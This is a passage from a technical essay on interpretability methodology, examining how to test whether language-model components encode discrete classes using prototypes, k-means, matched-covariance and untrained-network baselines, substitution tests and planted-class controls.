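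Some borders seem to match categories that people can name. Finlayson and colleagues computed a direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct from the difference between its average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Along it they found two areas, one containing activations from refusals and the other from compliant answers. Moving the activation at just one token into the refusal area made the model refuse a harmless request. They also found areas for English, Chinese and Greek, with English covering by far the largest range of angles. However, the researchers chose the refusal direction using the category they wanted to find. The result shows a border along that direction, but other parts of the border could cut through the category or separate activations for reasons nobody has named.

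*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that activations built from SAE features lack the plateaus of real activations, which are surrounding regions where small changes barely affect later layers. A centroid is also artificial, so later layers may tolerate small errors around it less well than around a real member of the class. Comparing centroids with exemplars and swaps would show whether this matters for a given component.

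### Yes/no decisions about continuous signals

If MLPs create the borders, the decisions might be visible in their neurons. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) claims to have found such decisions in GPT-2 Small. It proposes that an MLP makes a yes/no decision about whether a token needs nonlinear processing, while the signals it processes stay continuous.

Balogh fitted the best linear approximation to each MLP and used the size of the approximation's error to measure how much nonlinear processing a token received. In the last layer, seven neurons were usually active when the linear approximation worked well and much less often when it failed. An eighth, N2123, did the opposite. The table groups 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text by how many of the seven neurons were active. Perplexity measures prediction error, and the last column shows how much it rose when Balogh removed the whole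 MLP's output at those tokens.

| Active neurons out of seven | N2123 active | Average length of MLP output | Rise in perplexity without the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.7% | 194.1 | 43.3% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 126.1 | 31.6% |
| 4 | 10.3% | 88.6 | 19.1% |
| 7 | 0.5% | 70.0 | 10.1% |

The activity of these neurons clearly tracks how much the MLP contributes. In 1,000 random groups of neurons with broadly similar activity rates, the share of tokens activating the eighth neuron never varied by more than 53.5 percentage points, compared with 94.3 for the real group. But Balogh had selected only the real group for its contrasting activity, and that selection favours a pattern like this one.

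The evidence that the decision is yes/no is weaker. Balogh trained a classifier to predict whether a token was in the quarter with the most nonlinear processing. It was right 78.8 per cent of the time using the exact activations of eight neurons, and 79.2 per cent using only whether each neuron was on or off. The on/off states therefore worked as well as the exact activations, but both were only about four percentage points better than always answering "no", which would be right about 75 per cent of the time. The exact activations explained 36 per cent of the variance in the length of the MLP's output, while the on/off states explained only 22 per cent.

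The reported mutual exclusion between neurons also needs a baseline. Among tokens that activated N2123 or the first of the seven neurons, 95.7 per cent activated only one of them. If the two neurons were independent, we would expect about 89 per cent, given how often each is active.

None of these measurements tests whether the rest of the network needs only the on/off states. The classifier shows what information the neurons contain, and removing the whole MLP shows that its output matters more for some tokens. A direct test would run the model with each neuron's output replaced by one of two values, its average when on or its average when off. Balogh switched off only N2123, which changed perplexity by less than 0.1 per cent, and concluded that the neuron indicates the decision without causing it.

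It is also unclear how general the pattern is. Balogh did not find it cleanly in GPT-2 Medium or Large when looking at neurons with the same index numbers as in GPT-2 Small. Those numbers have no shared meaning across separately trained models, so this result is little evidence either way.

Both this paper and a follow-up, *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), are single-author preprints, so the follow-up is not an independent replication. The earlier paper reports the pattern in six of the model's 12 layers, but the later one reports comparable structure only in the last layer. N2123's output exceeds 1.0 for 6.2 per cent of tokens in the earlier paper and 11.3 per cent in the later one, although both used about half a million tokens from the same collection of Wikipedia text.

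## What does a good fit show?

A set of k prototypes can reproduce a component's activations well if the activations form k clusters, but also if they vary smoothly over a region small enough for the prototypes to cover. A good score is therefore evidence of classes only if activations without classes would have scored lower.

### Fitting a quantity that has no classes

Take a single number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its variance is 1/12. The best k prototypes sit at the middles of k equal intervals. Within each interval the number spreads evenly over a range of 1/k, so its variance there is 1/(12k²). Dividing this by 1/12 gives the unexplained share, 1/k², so

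variance explained = 1 − 1/k²

Two prototypes explain 75 per cent of the variance, four explain 94 per cent and ten explain 99 per cent, even though the data have no classes. Kolen made a similar objection to finite-state machines extracted from recurrent networks, arguing that the states can come from how we divide a continuous range.

Suppose half the values cluster around 0 and half around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group. The variance is 0.25 between the groups and 0.0025 within them, so two prototypes explain 0.25/0.2525, or 99 per cent, of the total variance. The table also includes a single bell-shaped group for comparison.

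| k | Evenly spread | One bell-shaped group | Two tight groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 64% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 89% | 81% | 99.3% |
| 4 | 94% | 88% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 99% | 98% | 99.9% |

A researcher who tried only k = 10 would get a score of at least 98 per cent in all three cases. Only the scores at small k distinguish the two tight groups from the other cases.

Rare large values can still produce an early jump. If nearly all values are close to 0 and a small fraction are spread evenly from 0 up to a large number, two prototypes explain about 89 per cent of the variance, even though there is no gap in the values. Plotting the activations along the line between two prototypes helps to check for a gap before calling the prototypes classes.

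### Many dimensions

Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a smooth cloud in that many dimensions can be very hard to cover. Choosing one of k prototypes conveys log₂ k bits. Rate-distortion theory, a part of information theory, gives the smallest average error that any code of that length can achieve. For Gaussian (bell-shaped) data with the same variance in each of d independent directions, it implies that

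variance explained ≤ 1 − k^(−2/d)

With 16,384 prototypes and 512 dimensions, the limit is 3.7 per cent. Explaining 80 per cent would take at least 594 bits, or about 10¹⁷⁹ prototypes. These figures are new calculations from the standard bound, not published measurements.

The bound applies to new data. On the data used for fitting, each centroid partly reproduces its own members because it is their average. If we divide n activations into k groups at random, the group averages explain (k − 1)/(n − 1) of the variance on average. For 100,000 activations and 16,384 groups, random groups explain 16 per cent, and k-means would do better because it chooses the groups to fit the data. With a million activations, random groups explain only 1.6 per cent.

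This limit is far below the 70 to 85 per cent that Stefan Heimersheim tentatively reported for random data alongside the k-means experiment on Pythia-70M. He posted both results in *stefanhex's shortform*, a thread of research notes. He told readers not to trust the random-data figure, and the thread contains no follow-up.

If his random data was spread evenly over all 512 dimensions, it could not have produced such scores on new data. The scores could have come from data concentrated in a few directions, or from fitting and scoring on the same small sample. They could also have come from the faulty formula in the first version of his main results, which gives 75 per cent for random numbers between 0 and 1 with a single prototype. The thread doesn't show which of these happened, if any, so the remark can't serve as a null baseline.

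### Matching the baseline to the activations

The limit of 3.7 per cent is not a fair baseline either, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Delisle and Tan found that one direction held 97 per cent of the variance in a middle layer of GPT-2. If activations were spread evenly along such a direction, ten prototypes along it would explain 99 per cent of that 97 per cent, or 96 per cent of the total variance.

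Less extreme differences in variance also matter, because the best code uses all its bits on the directions with the largest variance. The table gives the resulting limits for 16,384 prototypes and Gaussian data in 512 dimensions. The patterns of variance are invented, and k-means would score somewhat below each limit.

| Variance in the i-th largest direction | Most that the prototypes can explain |
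|---|---|
| The same in every direction | 4% |
| Proportional to 1/i | 39% |
| Proportional to 1/i² | 90% |

None of these clouds has classes. In Pythia-70M, k-means explained 72 to 87 per cent of the variance, which is far above the first limit but below the third. We can't interpret that score without knowing how the variance of the real activations was distributed.

A null baseline should therefore match the covariance of the real activations, meaning the variance of each dimension and the correlations between dimensions. The researcher draws the same number of random vectors from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and repeats the whole test on them with the same k and the same split between fitting and scoring. Any difference in score must come from something the covariance does not capture, such as gaps between bunches.

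This baseline is strict because real classes contribute to the covariance. If the activations form many clusters, the Gaussian has extra variance in the directions that separate them, which makes it easier to fit. The difference between the two scores can therefore understate how much class structure there is.

Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, applied such a baseline to models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. For each vocabulary item, Abrahao averaged the activations at positions where that item came next. Abrahao then clustered these averages with k-means and measured how many times tighter the clusters were than clusters with shuffled members.

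| Vocabulary items | Real averages | Gaussian with matched covariance |
|---|---|---|
| About 500 frequent items | 20–31 times | 12–25 times |
| About 24,000 to 26,000 items | 703–865 times | 458–769 times |

Finding clusters 800 times tighter than shuffled ones is weak evidence of categories, because smooth random data come close to the same figure. The averages for the real data exceeded those for the Gaussian data by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.75. An earlier version of the work relied on the comparison with shuffled clusters, which mostly measures how well k-means divides any cloud of points that is longer in some directions than in others.

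Abrahao clustered averages rather than individual activations, so this comparison does not supply the missing baseline for Pythia-70M. But in a late layer of that model, one average for each of 24,403 possible next tokens explained only 17 per cent of the variance of individual activations. K-means explained far more with fewer prototypes, although in other layers, so its clusters probably do not correspond closely to the next token.

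A better fit than the matched Gaussian's shows only that the activations have some structure, and that structure may be trivial. In Llama-3.1-8B, one direction accounts for 97 per cent of the variance, almost entirely because of the first token. Two prototypes, one for first tokens and one for all others, should explain about 97 per cent of the variance, while two prototypes fitted to a matched Gaussian would explain about 62 per cent. The two classes are real, but they don't show anything about how the model handles the rest of the text.

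The covariance also sets an upper limit on the score, whatever clusters k-means finds. Because k prototypes can differ from their average in at most k − 1 independent directions, they cannot explain more variance than the k − 1 directions with the largest variance do. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) examined numerical representations of language models' answers and found that explaining 90 per cent of the variance took 60 to 110 directions. Fifty prototypes could not reach 90 per cent on such data, because they cover at most 49 directions.

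The same study shows why the number of clusters is weak evidence by itself. Across 12 topics, one clustering procedure found 22 to 41 clusters per topic, another found 6 to 17, and a third suggested 4 to 23. A researcher who reports "17 classes" should show that another reasonable procedure gives a similar number.

When researchers select the most promising clusters from many candidates, the baseline has to go through the same selection. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched for groups of SAE features whose activations formed a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. The researchers selected 13 groups, then divided the features at random into groups of the same sizes and applied the same screening. Three of the random groups passed. The difference between 13 and three is some evidence of real structure, but because random groups can also pass, passing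 does not establish that a particular group is real.

### What an untrained network can produce

Another kind of baseline is an untrained copy of the network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random parameters. A language model described each sampled feature, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in new passages activated the feature.

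In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. In many settings, the SAEs also explained a similar share of the variance in both. Trained networks had a clearer advantage in the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained network a new random vector at every position instead of the usual vector for each token. The descriptions then did little better than chance, and the SAEs often explained much less of the variance.

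The control suggests that a good fit can come from repeated tokens. Even an untrained network starts from the same vector every time the token "cat" appears, so its activations contain repeated patterns. Suppose each token has its own unrelated random vector, and the most common 16,000 tokens make up 90 per cent of the text. With one prototype for each of those tokens, we could explain about 90 per cent of the variance of the input vectors. The prototypes would correspond to real classes, but those classes would just be the tokens.

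*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that SAEs explained about the same fraction of the variance in trained and untrained versions of Pythia-70M. A high score on ordinary text may therefore reflect repetition in the text more than anything the network learned.

Clusters can look interpretable even in an untrained network. One that contains only occurrences of "cat", for example, is easy to recognise and describe. Gemini's score of 97 per cent on clusters from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct therefore needs a comparison with clusters from an untrained copy. Some of the clusters are better evidence of learning than that score. Many different abstract nouns have no reason to cluster together if their token vectors are random, so a cluster of abstract nouns suggests that training brought them together.

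Heap and colleagues proposed measuring part of this difference with the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens. The entropy is 0 bits if a feature responds to only one token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. In trained networks the entropy rose in later layers, while in random ones it tended to stay low. The same calculation works for the tokens in a cluster. The researchers stressed that SAEs may still learn something from trained networks, but that a high average interpretability score is not enough to show that they do.

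Other measures also separate trained from untrained networks. Abrahao divided the vocabulary into ten categories and measured how much of the variance lay between them. In the language model OLMo-2, this share rose from 0.2 per cent before training to about 10 per cent at the end. The categories came from the final network, which biases the comparison in its favour, but the share followed a similar course during training when ordinary parts of speech were used as the categories.

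Researchers can also randomise the method of analysis instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some of the SAEs' parts fixed at random values. Ordinary SAEs explained 85 per cent of the variance. SAEs whose dictionary vectors had to stay within about 37 degrees of random starting directions explained 79 per cent, and those with fixed random vectors explained 58 per cent. The nearly random dictionaries were almost as interpretable as the ordinary ones (0.88 against 0.90) and did about as well at editing facts.

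Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, four types of SAE all explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, mostly the common ones. The study did not test k-means, but it suggests a useful baseline, which is to choose k recorded activations at random as exemplars and score the resulting clusters in the same way as the k-means clusters. If the random exemplars give equally interpretable clusters, interpretability does not show that k-means found the right boundaries.

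### A head that groups words by similarity

Attention head L1H5 in GPT-2 small seems to work with categories. It attends from "cat" to "dog" and "horse", and from "red" to "green" and "blue". If the text contains no other word from the same category, it attends to the first token. An informal study grouped 3,000 common English tokens by how strongly the head connected them, and many of the groups were easy to recognise.

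But the head does not attend from "cat" to "cat", even when the word appears twice. A rule that depended only on category would treat "cat" and "dog" alike, so it could not produce this behaviour. The study explained it with the formula the head uses to compare two token vectors, x and y. Its most important part can be written as

score = Σ λᵢ (pᵢ · x)(pᵢ · y)

where the pᵢ are fixed directions and the λᵢ are positive or negative weights. When two tokens point the same way along a direction with a positive weight, their score rises. Along a direction with a negative weight, it falls. A token agrees with itself in every direction, so the negative weights lower its score with itself. On average, the score was highest for pairs with a cosine similarity of about 0.95, and lower for identical vectors.

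An invented example with two directions shows how this imitates categories. Let the score be x₁y₁ − 2x₂y₂, and let the vectors be (2, 1) for "cat", (2, −1) for "dog", (−2, 1) for "red" and (−2, −1) for "blue". The first number in each vector separates animals from colours, and the second separates the words within each category.

| Pair | Score with real vectors | Score with category averages |
|---|---|---|
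| cat and dog | 6 | 4 |
| cat and cat | 2 | 4 |
| cat and blue | −2 | −4 |
| cat and red | −6 | −4 |

The two category averages, (2, 0) and (−2, 0), explain 80 per cent of the variance and still separate animals from colours, but they remove the head's tendency to avoid repeating the same word. A researcher who measured only how much attention stayed within a category would wrongly conclude that the prototypes had captured the head's behaviour.

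The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The study found that 33 of 64 weights were negative, but about half would be negative in a random matrix too. Weakening or reversing the negative weights is a better test, and it made tokens attend to themselves more while the attention between related words remained. The researchers did not substitute category averages in the model, so we don't know how much of its behaviour this would preserve.

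### What a good fit supports

Matched Gaussians and untrained networks provide baselines for variance explained. Behavioural scores need a different baseline, because an untrained network predicts text badly whatever activations it receives. One option is to add a random error to each real activation, as large as the difference between that activation and its prototype. If this worsens the network's predictions no more than substituting the prototypes does, the prototypes may score well only because later layers are insensitive to errors of that size.

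That tolerance can be large. The random turns of about 40 degrees barely affected GPT-2 small's output, even though they produce a squared error equal to 47 per cent of the activation's squared length. Prototypes could therefore miss much of each activation and still preserve the output, even if they don't correspond to any classes.

With these comparisons in place, each result supports a specific conclusion. All the scores in the table are for held-out inputs.

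| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The prototypes explain much of the variance | A choice among k vectors describes these activations to the measured accuracy |
| The score is well above that of a Gaussian with matched covariance and bends at small k | The activations bunch more than their covariance requires |
| The score is also well above that of an untrained copy of the network | Training contributed to the bunching |
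| Substitution barely changes the outputs, while random errors of the same size change them more | Later layers can largely do without the remainder |
| A rule about the input assigns prototypes as successfully as the nearest-prototype rule | The researcher has identified what determines the class |

The fourth result is the closest to the functional claim, but a graded quantity can produce it too. If later layers need the temperature only to the nearest few degrees, ten prototypes along a line may preserve every output. The test would show that ten levels are enough, not that the network has ten classes. Comparing several values of k, or moving gradually between two activations, can help distinguish a graded quantity from discrete classes.

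All five results also apply only to the kinds of input that the researcher tested.

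## What does a poor fit rule out?

Imagine that a researcher fits 16 prototypes to the output of an attention head, substitutes them on new text and recovers only 30 per cent of the loss. It is tempting to conclude that the head has no discrete classes. But the researcher had reason to expect a high score only if all six of these statements were true:

1. The activations fall into discrete classes that later layers rely on.
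2. There are at most 16 classes.
3. The classes sit in this head.
4. They show on the test inputs.
5. One prototype can replace every activation in a class.
6. The fitting procedure found good prototypes.

The low score refutes the conjunction of the six. At least one of them is false, but it need not be the first.

Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* traces it to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued in the early twentieth century that physicists can test hypotheses only in groups. A hypothesis yields a prediction only when combined with other assumptions, for example about how the instruments work. When the prediction fails, Duhem wrote, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument from physics to all knowledge.

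Astronomy has examples of both outcomes. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. Their calculations led them to Neptune in 1846. They also proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's departure from its predicted orbit, but no such planet existed. Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit.

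Quine held that people can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, if they change enough of their other beliefs. Larry Laudan replied in 1990 that this may be possible without being reasonable. Similarly, anyone can blame a prototype test's low score on bad fitting, but this is reasonable only if better fitting raises the score. The test's other assumptions can be checked in their own ways.

### Too few prototypes

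Suppose a component has K equally common classes, all the same distance apart and with no spread inside them. The best k prototypes then explain

variance explained = (k − 1) / (K − 1)

for any k up to K. With 40 classes, 16 prototypes explain 38 per cent of the variance and 20 explain 49 per cent. The score climbs in a straight line, reaches 100 per cent at k = 40 and stays there. By comparison, 16 prototypes explain more than 99 per cent of a quantity spread evenly along a line. At small k, then, perfectly discrete classes can score much worse than no classes at all.

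To check whether a poor fit comes from using too few prototypes, a researcher can raise their number, k, until the score on held-out inputs levels off or there are too few activations to fit more. If the search stops earlier, the conclusion covers only the values of k tried. *Concentration, Not Uncertainty* (2026) shows how to report such a search. It clustered a set of images, represented in three ways, at eight values of k from 5 to 100, with ten random starts each, and published every score. The measure was the silhouette, which is close to 1 when points are much nearer to their own cluster than to the next one and close to 0 when clusters overlap. The highest value was 0.16, which counts against well-separated clusters at k up to 100, but not at k = 500.

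### Several classifications at once

A component may sort its inputs in several independent ways. Suppose there are ten yes/no properties, each equally likely to be true or false, and each adds one of two vectors to the activation. This gives 1,024 combinations. If every property contributes the same variance, 16 prototypes can represent every combination of four properties and average over the other six, which explains 40 per cent of the variance. A standard bound from information theory shows that no set of 16 could explain more than 55 per cent. Replacing the activations with these prototypes would damage any output that depends on the lost properties.

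Yet the activation is just a sum:

a = u₁ + u₂ + … + u₁₀

where u₁ is one of the two vectors for the first property, u₂ one of the two for the second, and so on. These are additive prototypes. Ten pairs, or 20 vectors, reproduce all 1,024 activations exactly.

Additive prototypes need fewer vectors than a single list, but not fewer bits. *iEEG Can Help EEG* (2026), which compresses recordings of brain activity this way, shows that choosing one vector from each of M lists of K vectors takes M log₂ K bits. Ten choices between two vectors therefore take 10 bits, as does one choice among 1,024. Using fewer vectors relies on the extra assumption that each property has the same effect whatever the others are. This assumption is false if, for example, a component responds only when two properties are both present. If all four combinations are equally common, a sum then explains only two thirds of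 the variance, while four ordinary prototypes explain all of it. Comparing the two fits on common combinations therefore tests the assumption.

When researchers know the properties, they can fit the vectors from labels, as Makelov and colleagues did for names in GPT-2 small. Without labels, they can run k-means, subtract each activation's centroid from it, run k-means again on the remainders, and repeat. *Codebook Features* used a related method, product quantisation, in some of its networks. This method cuts each activation into segments, fits a separate list of vectors to each segment, and joins the chosen vectors end to end.

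In *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize*, Osakuade and King (2026) studied Mandarin and Yorùbá, in which the pitch of a syllable helps distinguish words. They took activations from speech models trained on unlabelled recordings, replaced the activations with prototypes, and trained classifiers to identify the vowel and its tone from the prototypes. A perfect classifier would score 1.

| What the classifier received | Mandarin vowel | Mandarin tone | Yorùbá vowel | Yorùbá tone |
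|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| One list of 500 centroids | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| A list of 50, then 450 for the remainders | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

A single list of centroids preserved vowel information but lost much of the tone information. Even 10,000 centroids did not restore the original tone score, though splitting the same 500 vectors between two lists recovered part of the loss. Osakuade and King suggest that vowels differ from one another much more than tones do in these activations, so k-means uses its centroids to separate vowels. A researcher who knew nothing about tone might have concluded from the single list that the activations encoded no classes beyond vowels. The classifiers measure only what information survives, and nobody ran the speech models with the prototypes in place of the original activations.

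### Classes that a component does not carry alone

A component can encode a class along with much other information. Suppose that the first number in an activation is close to 1 for one class and close to −1 for the other, and that 20 further numbers vary independently with a variance of 1 each. The first number is enough to identify the class. But the average squared distance between two activations is about 40 when they belong to the same class and 44 when they don't, so a method that groups activations by distance has little information for separating the classes. The correct class averages explain about 5 per cent of the variance. Replacing each activation with its class average also removes the information in the other 20 numbers, which later layers may need.

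Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, found a similar gap between the information a classifier can extract and the information distances reflect. Truong took 15 measurements of small transformers at various points in training, then briefly changed a training setting and observed how their later loss responded. Within a training run, the measurements helped to predict the response. Truong then used distances between the measurements to match points from different runs that would respond alike. The matches improved by 16 per cent, but 30 per cent of control runs, in which Truong shuffled the informative part of the measurements, did at least as well. Because the matching task also compared separate runs, the use of distances may not be the only reason for the gap.

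To check for a class of this kind, the researcher replaces only the part of the activation that carries it. In the example with 21 numbers, the researcher sets only the first number to its class's exact value, 1 or −1. The output should hardly change. Switching that number to the other class's value should then change the output in the way the proposed class predicts. If it doesn't, later layers may not be using that number. If both results hold, the component carries a discrete class among other things, even though whole-activation prototypes failed. Another way to keep the extra information is to model an activation as a region and a position within it, as Shafran and colleagues do.

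Several components may also encode one class together. For example, two heads might each write a single number, with later layers outputting "coat" when the sum is above 0.5.

| Month | Head A | Head B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| March | 6 | −5 | 1 |
| May | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| July | 7 | −7 | 0 |
| September | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| November | 9 | −8 | 1 |

Neither head's output separates cold months from warm ones. The best two prototypes for head A are 2.5 and 6.75, and substituting them gives the wrong output for September and November. But the sum of the two heads' outputs takes only two values, so two prototypes for the sum give the right output for every month. Repeating the test on groups of components, or on the residual stream after all of them have written to it, can detect classes that are encoded jointly like this.

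Several components can also encode the same class. Replacing one component's activation with its average then barely changes the output, so the loss recovered is almost meaningless for that component. Here too, the researcher has to replace the activations of all these components at once. In the codebook transformers, swapping codes in a single MLP layer had much less effect than swapping them in several.

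### Bad prototypes

Even when a component has k classes, the k vectors a researcher substitutes for them may represent them poorly. A class's average, for example, may resemble none of its members. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have length 1 and are at right angles, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), has length 0.71. The average of m vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another, has length 1/√m, which is 0.5 for four vectors and 0.1 for a hundred. Unrelated directions in a space of many dimensions are usually close to right angles, so the average of a broad class can be very short.

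Later layers may never have received a vector like the prototype. If the prototype replaces one head's output, its reduced length gives it less influence relative to everything else in the residual stream. If it replaces the whole residual stream, the transformer's rescaling step restores its length but not its direction. In the two-vector example, that direction is 45 degrees from both originals, slightly more than the random turns that GPT-2 small tolerated.

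The researcher can check whether averaging caused the poor fit by repeating the test with exemplars, and with centroids scaled up to the typical length of their members. If exemplars preserve the output and centroids don't, averaging was the cause. If neither preserves it, the cause is probably something else, and the researcher can confirm this by swapping real activations within each proposed class.

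The search for prototypes can also go wrong. Suppose three tight, equally large clusters lie on a line at 0, 10 and 20, and k-means starts with two prototypes near 0 and one at 15. The activations at 10 and 20 are both nearest to the prototype at 15, which is already their average, so it stays there. The other two prototypes stay near 0 because only the activations there are nearest to them. K-means therefore stops with prototypes that explain 75 per cent of the variance, although one prototype at the centre of each cluster would explain nearly all of it.

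Choosing better starting points helps. According to *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025), people who cluster speech usually start with k-means++, which picks starting points at random but favours those far from the ones it has already picked. Researchers should also report how much results vary from run to run.

Keeping only the run with the lowest squared error is not enough if the test is about behaviour. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested 15 SAEs by using them to alter a model's internal states. All 15 did better than a random direction, but the results varied between random seeds by more than the size of the effect under study, and reconstruction error did not predict which SAEs would work best. This evidence comes from SAEs in an astronomical model, but k-means prototypes could have the same problem. It is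 therefore safer to run the substitution with several fitted sets.

### Inputs that rarely use the classes

A head might sort the names of months into four classes and do something different on all other words. If month names make up one token in a thousand of the test text, k-means will probably give them one prototype or none, and the overall score will reflect the other 999 tokens. To guard against this, the researcher can replace the head's output with its average and measure how much the model's output changes on each input. The researcher can then run the test on the inputs with the largest changes, using similar numbers from each proposed class. A failure on those inputs is stronger evidence against the classes, but only for those inputs.

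Inputs may also contain too little information for a network to sort them. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a process with four hidden states. At each step the process emitted one of six symbols, with probabilities that depended on its state, and then moved to its next state at random. The symbols revealed the state clearly in one condition, partly in another, and barely in a third. X trained five networks for each condition, and all 15 predicted the next symbol almost as well as mathematically possible.

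X fitted four centroids to the residual stream and matched each to a hidden state. Substituting a state's centroid should make the network predict the symbols typical of that state. The table gives the KL divergence from the correct probabilities, so lower is better.

| Symbols reveal the state | No substitution | Right centroid | Wrong centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
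| Partly | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |

This difference between right and wrong centroids disappeared when the symbols barely revealed the state. Swapping in real activations gave a similar pattern. An activation from a different cluster changed the output more than one from the same cluster did, by 0.227 when the symbols were clear, 0.072 when they partly revealed the state and 0.002 when they barely revealed it.

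The failure in the hardest condition occurred because no predictor could reliably work out which of its four states the data-generating process was in, not because the network was bad or the procedure never works. The best a predictor could do was give each state a probability, which is a graded quantity. Categories in the world therefore don't guarantee classes in the network, and a researcher who expects classes should first check that the inputs allow the network to tell the categories apart.

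### Planting classes to measure sensitivity

Each of these checks addresses one cause of failure. A positive control tests the whole procedure by adding classes of known size to the same activations and finding the smallest ones it can detect. For a prototype test, the researcher can

1. assign the recorded inputs at random to a few groups,
2. choose a random direction for each group and add a vector of length s in that direction to all its activations,
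3. rerun the fitting and scoring with the same k, the same number of starts and the same split of the data,
4. check whether the clusters match the planted groups, and
5. repeat with other random groups and directions, reducing s until the test finds the groups less than, say, 80 per cent of the time.

K-means can miss two groups even if there is a wide gap between them, as a rough calculation shows. Shifting half the activations one way along a random direction and the other half the opposite way creates two groups. K-means with k = 2 makes whichever split reduces the squared error most. Splitting a bell-shaped distribution in two explains 64 per cent of its variance. If the original activations are bell-shaped along their widest direction, and that direction holds 20 per cent of their variance, the two groups must add about 13 per cent to the original variance for k-means to find them.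 A larger k lowers this threshold.

Step 4 compares clusters with groups because a method can reconstruct activations well without finding what the researcher planted. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generated artificial activations from known features, some correlated or nested inside others. One kind of SAE reconstructed the activations better by exploiting the overlap between features without learning the features themselves. Planted classes should also resemble the proposed classes. If the proposed classes are nested or very unequal in size, a control with a few equal, well-separated groups is too easy.

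Planting known structure in real activations is also safer than building a fully artificial dataset. *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* (2026) tested a method for certifying that one dictionary of features recovers another's. All 43,838 certificates it issued on artificial dictionaries were correct, but none of its certificates on trained dictionaries was informative.

Truong used a planted signal to interpret the failure to match networks from different runs. The study planted a known amount of information about each network's response in the 15 measurements and repeated the entire analysis at five signal strengths. About 20 per cent of control runs did as well as the planted signal at strength 0.5, and fewer than 2 per cent did at strength 1. On a common scale, the smallest signal the test reliably detected was 0.71, while the real measurements scored 0.09. The failure is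 therefore evidence against a signal of 0.71 or more, and Truong makes no claim about weaker ones. The control also covers only signals that add up linearly.

Where a researcher plants the signal matters as much as its size. In *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, Su and Zhang (2026) asked whether features computed from short drone videos contained information about how fast the drone was approaching or receding. They compressed the features from 512 numbers to two and tried to predict the speed from those. The predictions had a correlation of 0.08 with the true speed. In simulations, 0.60 was the smallest correlation that the test would detect 80 per cent of the time. When Su and Zhang planted a signal after the compression, the test found it at least as often as in the simulations. But the test never found a signal planted in the original 512 numbers, even one with a correlation of 0.79 with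 the true speed, because the compression removed it.

Prototype tests can have the same blind spot. Sixteen prototypes differ along at most 15 directions, and k-means chooses the directions with the most variance. Planting has to come before any step that removes or rescales part of the activations, and the researcher should try low-variance directions as well as random ones.

Researchers can't validate the substitution step with planted groups, because the later layers have never learned to use them. They need to run the same substitution on a network that has been shown to rely on classes, such as the transformers trained with codebooks or those that X trained with clear symbols.

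The detection rate also determines how much a failure should lower confidence that a component has classes. Suppose a researcher thinks a component is as likely to have classes as not, and that a component without classes passes the test 5 per cent of the time. If the test detects real classes 90 per cent of the time, a failure lowers the probability of classes from 50 to about 10 per cent. If it detects them 30 per cent of the time, a failure lowers the probability only to about 42 per cent.

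### The form of a negative conclusion

A failure that has survived these checks supports a bounded claim about one component, one distribution of inputs, a maximum k and a required score. Here is an invented example:

*On English web text, no set of up to 4,096 prototypes that k-means found for this head recovered more than 60 per cent of the loss, measured against the best constant. We required 90 per cent. The same clustering procedure found planted classes that held at least 2 per cent of the variance.*

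A claim that a component does or doesn't encode discrete classes is definite only for a stated set of inputs and number of classes. A negative claim also needs to include the size of the planted classes, because otherwise readers can't tell what the test would have missed.

*A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors, estimates that its comparisons had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 1.5 to 1.7 points in a standard accuracy measure. It adds that they could also have detected a smaller difference, but with a lower probability. Failing to find a difference doesn't establish that two detectors are equivalent, which takes a separate calculation. Similarly, a component whose prototypes miss the required score of 90 per cent may still encode classes that account for most of its effect.

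The researcher should fix the required score before seeing the results. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that researchers can otherwise respond to a disappointing score by quietly weakening their claim, whereas a claim that misses a fixed threshold has failed in a specific way. It credits three of its most useful findings to failures that its thresholds made hard to explain away. The threshold should depend on the claim. The prototypes must preserve nearly all the behaviour to support the claim that later layers use only the class, but not to support the claim that the class is one of several things a head carries.

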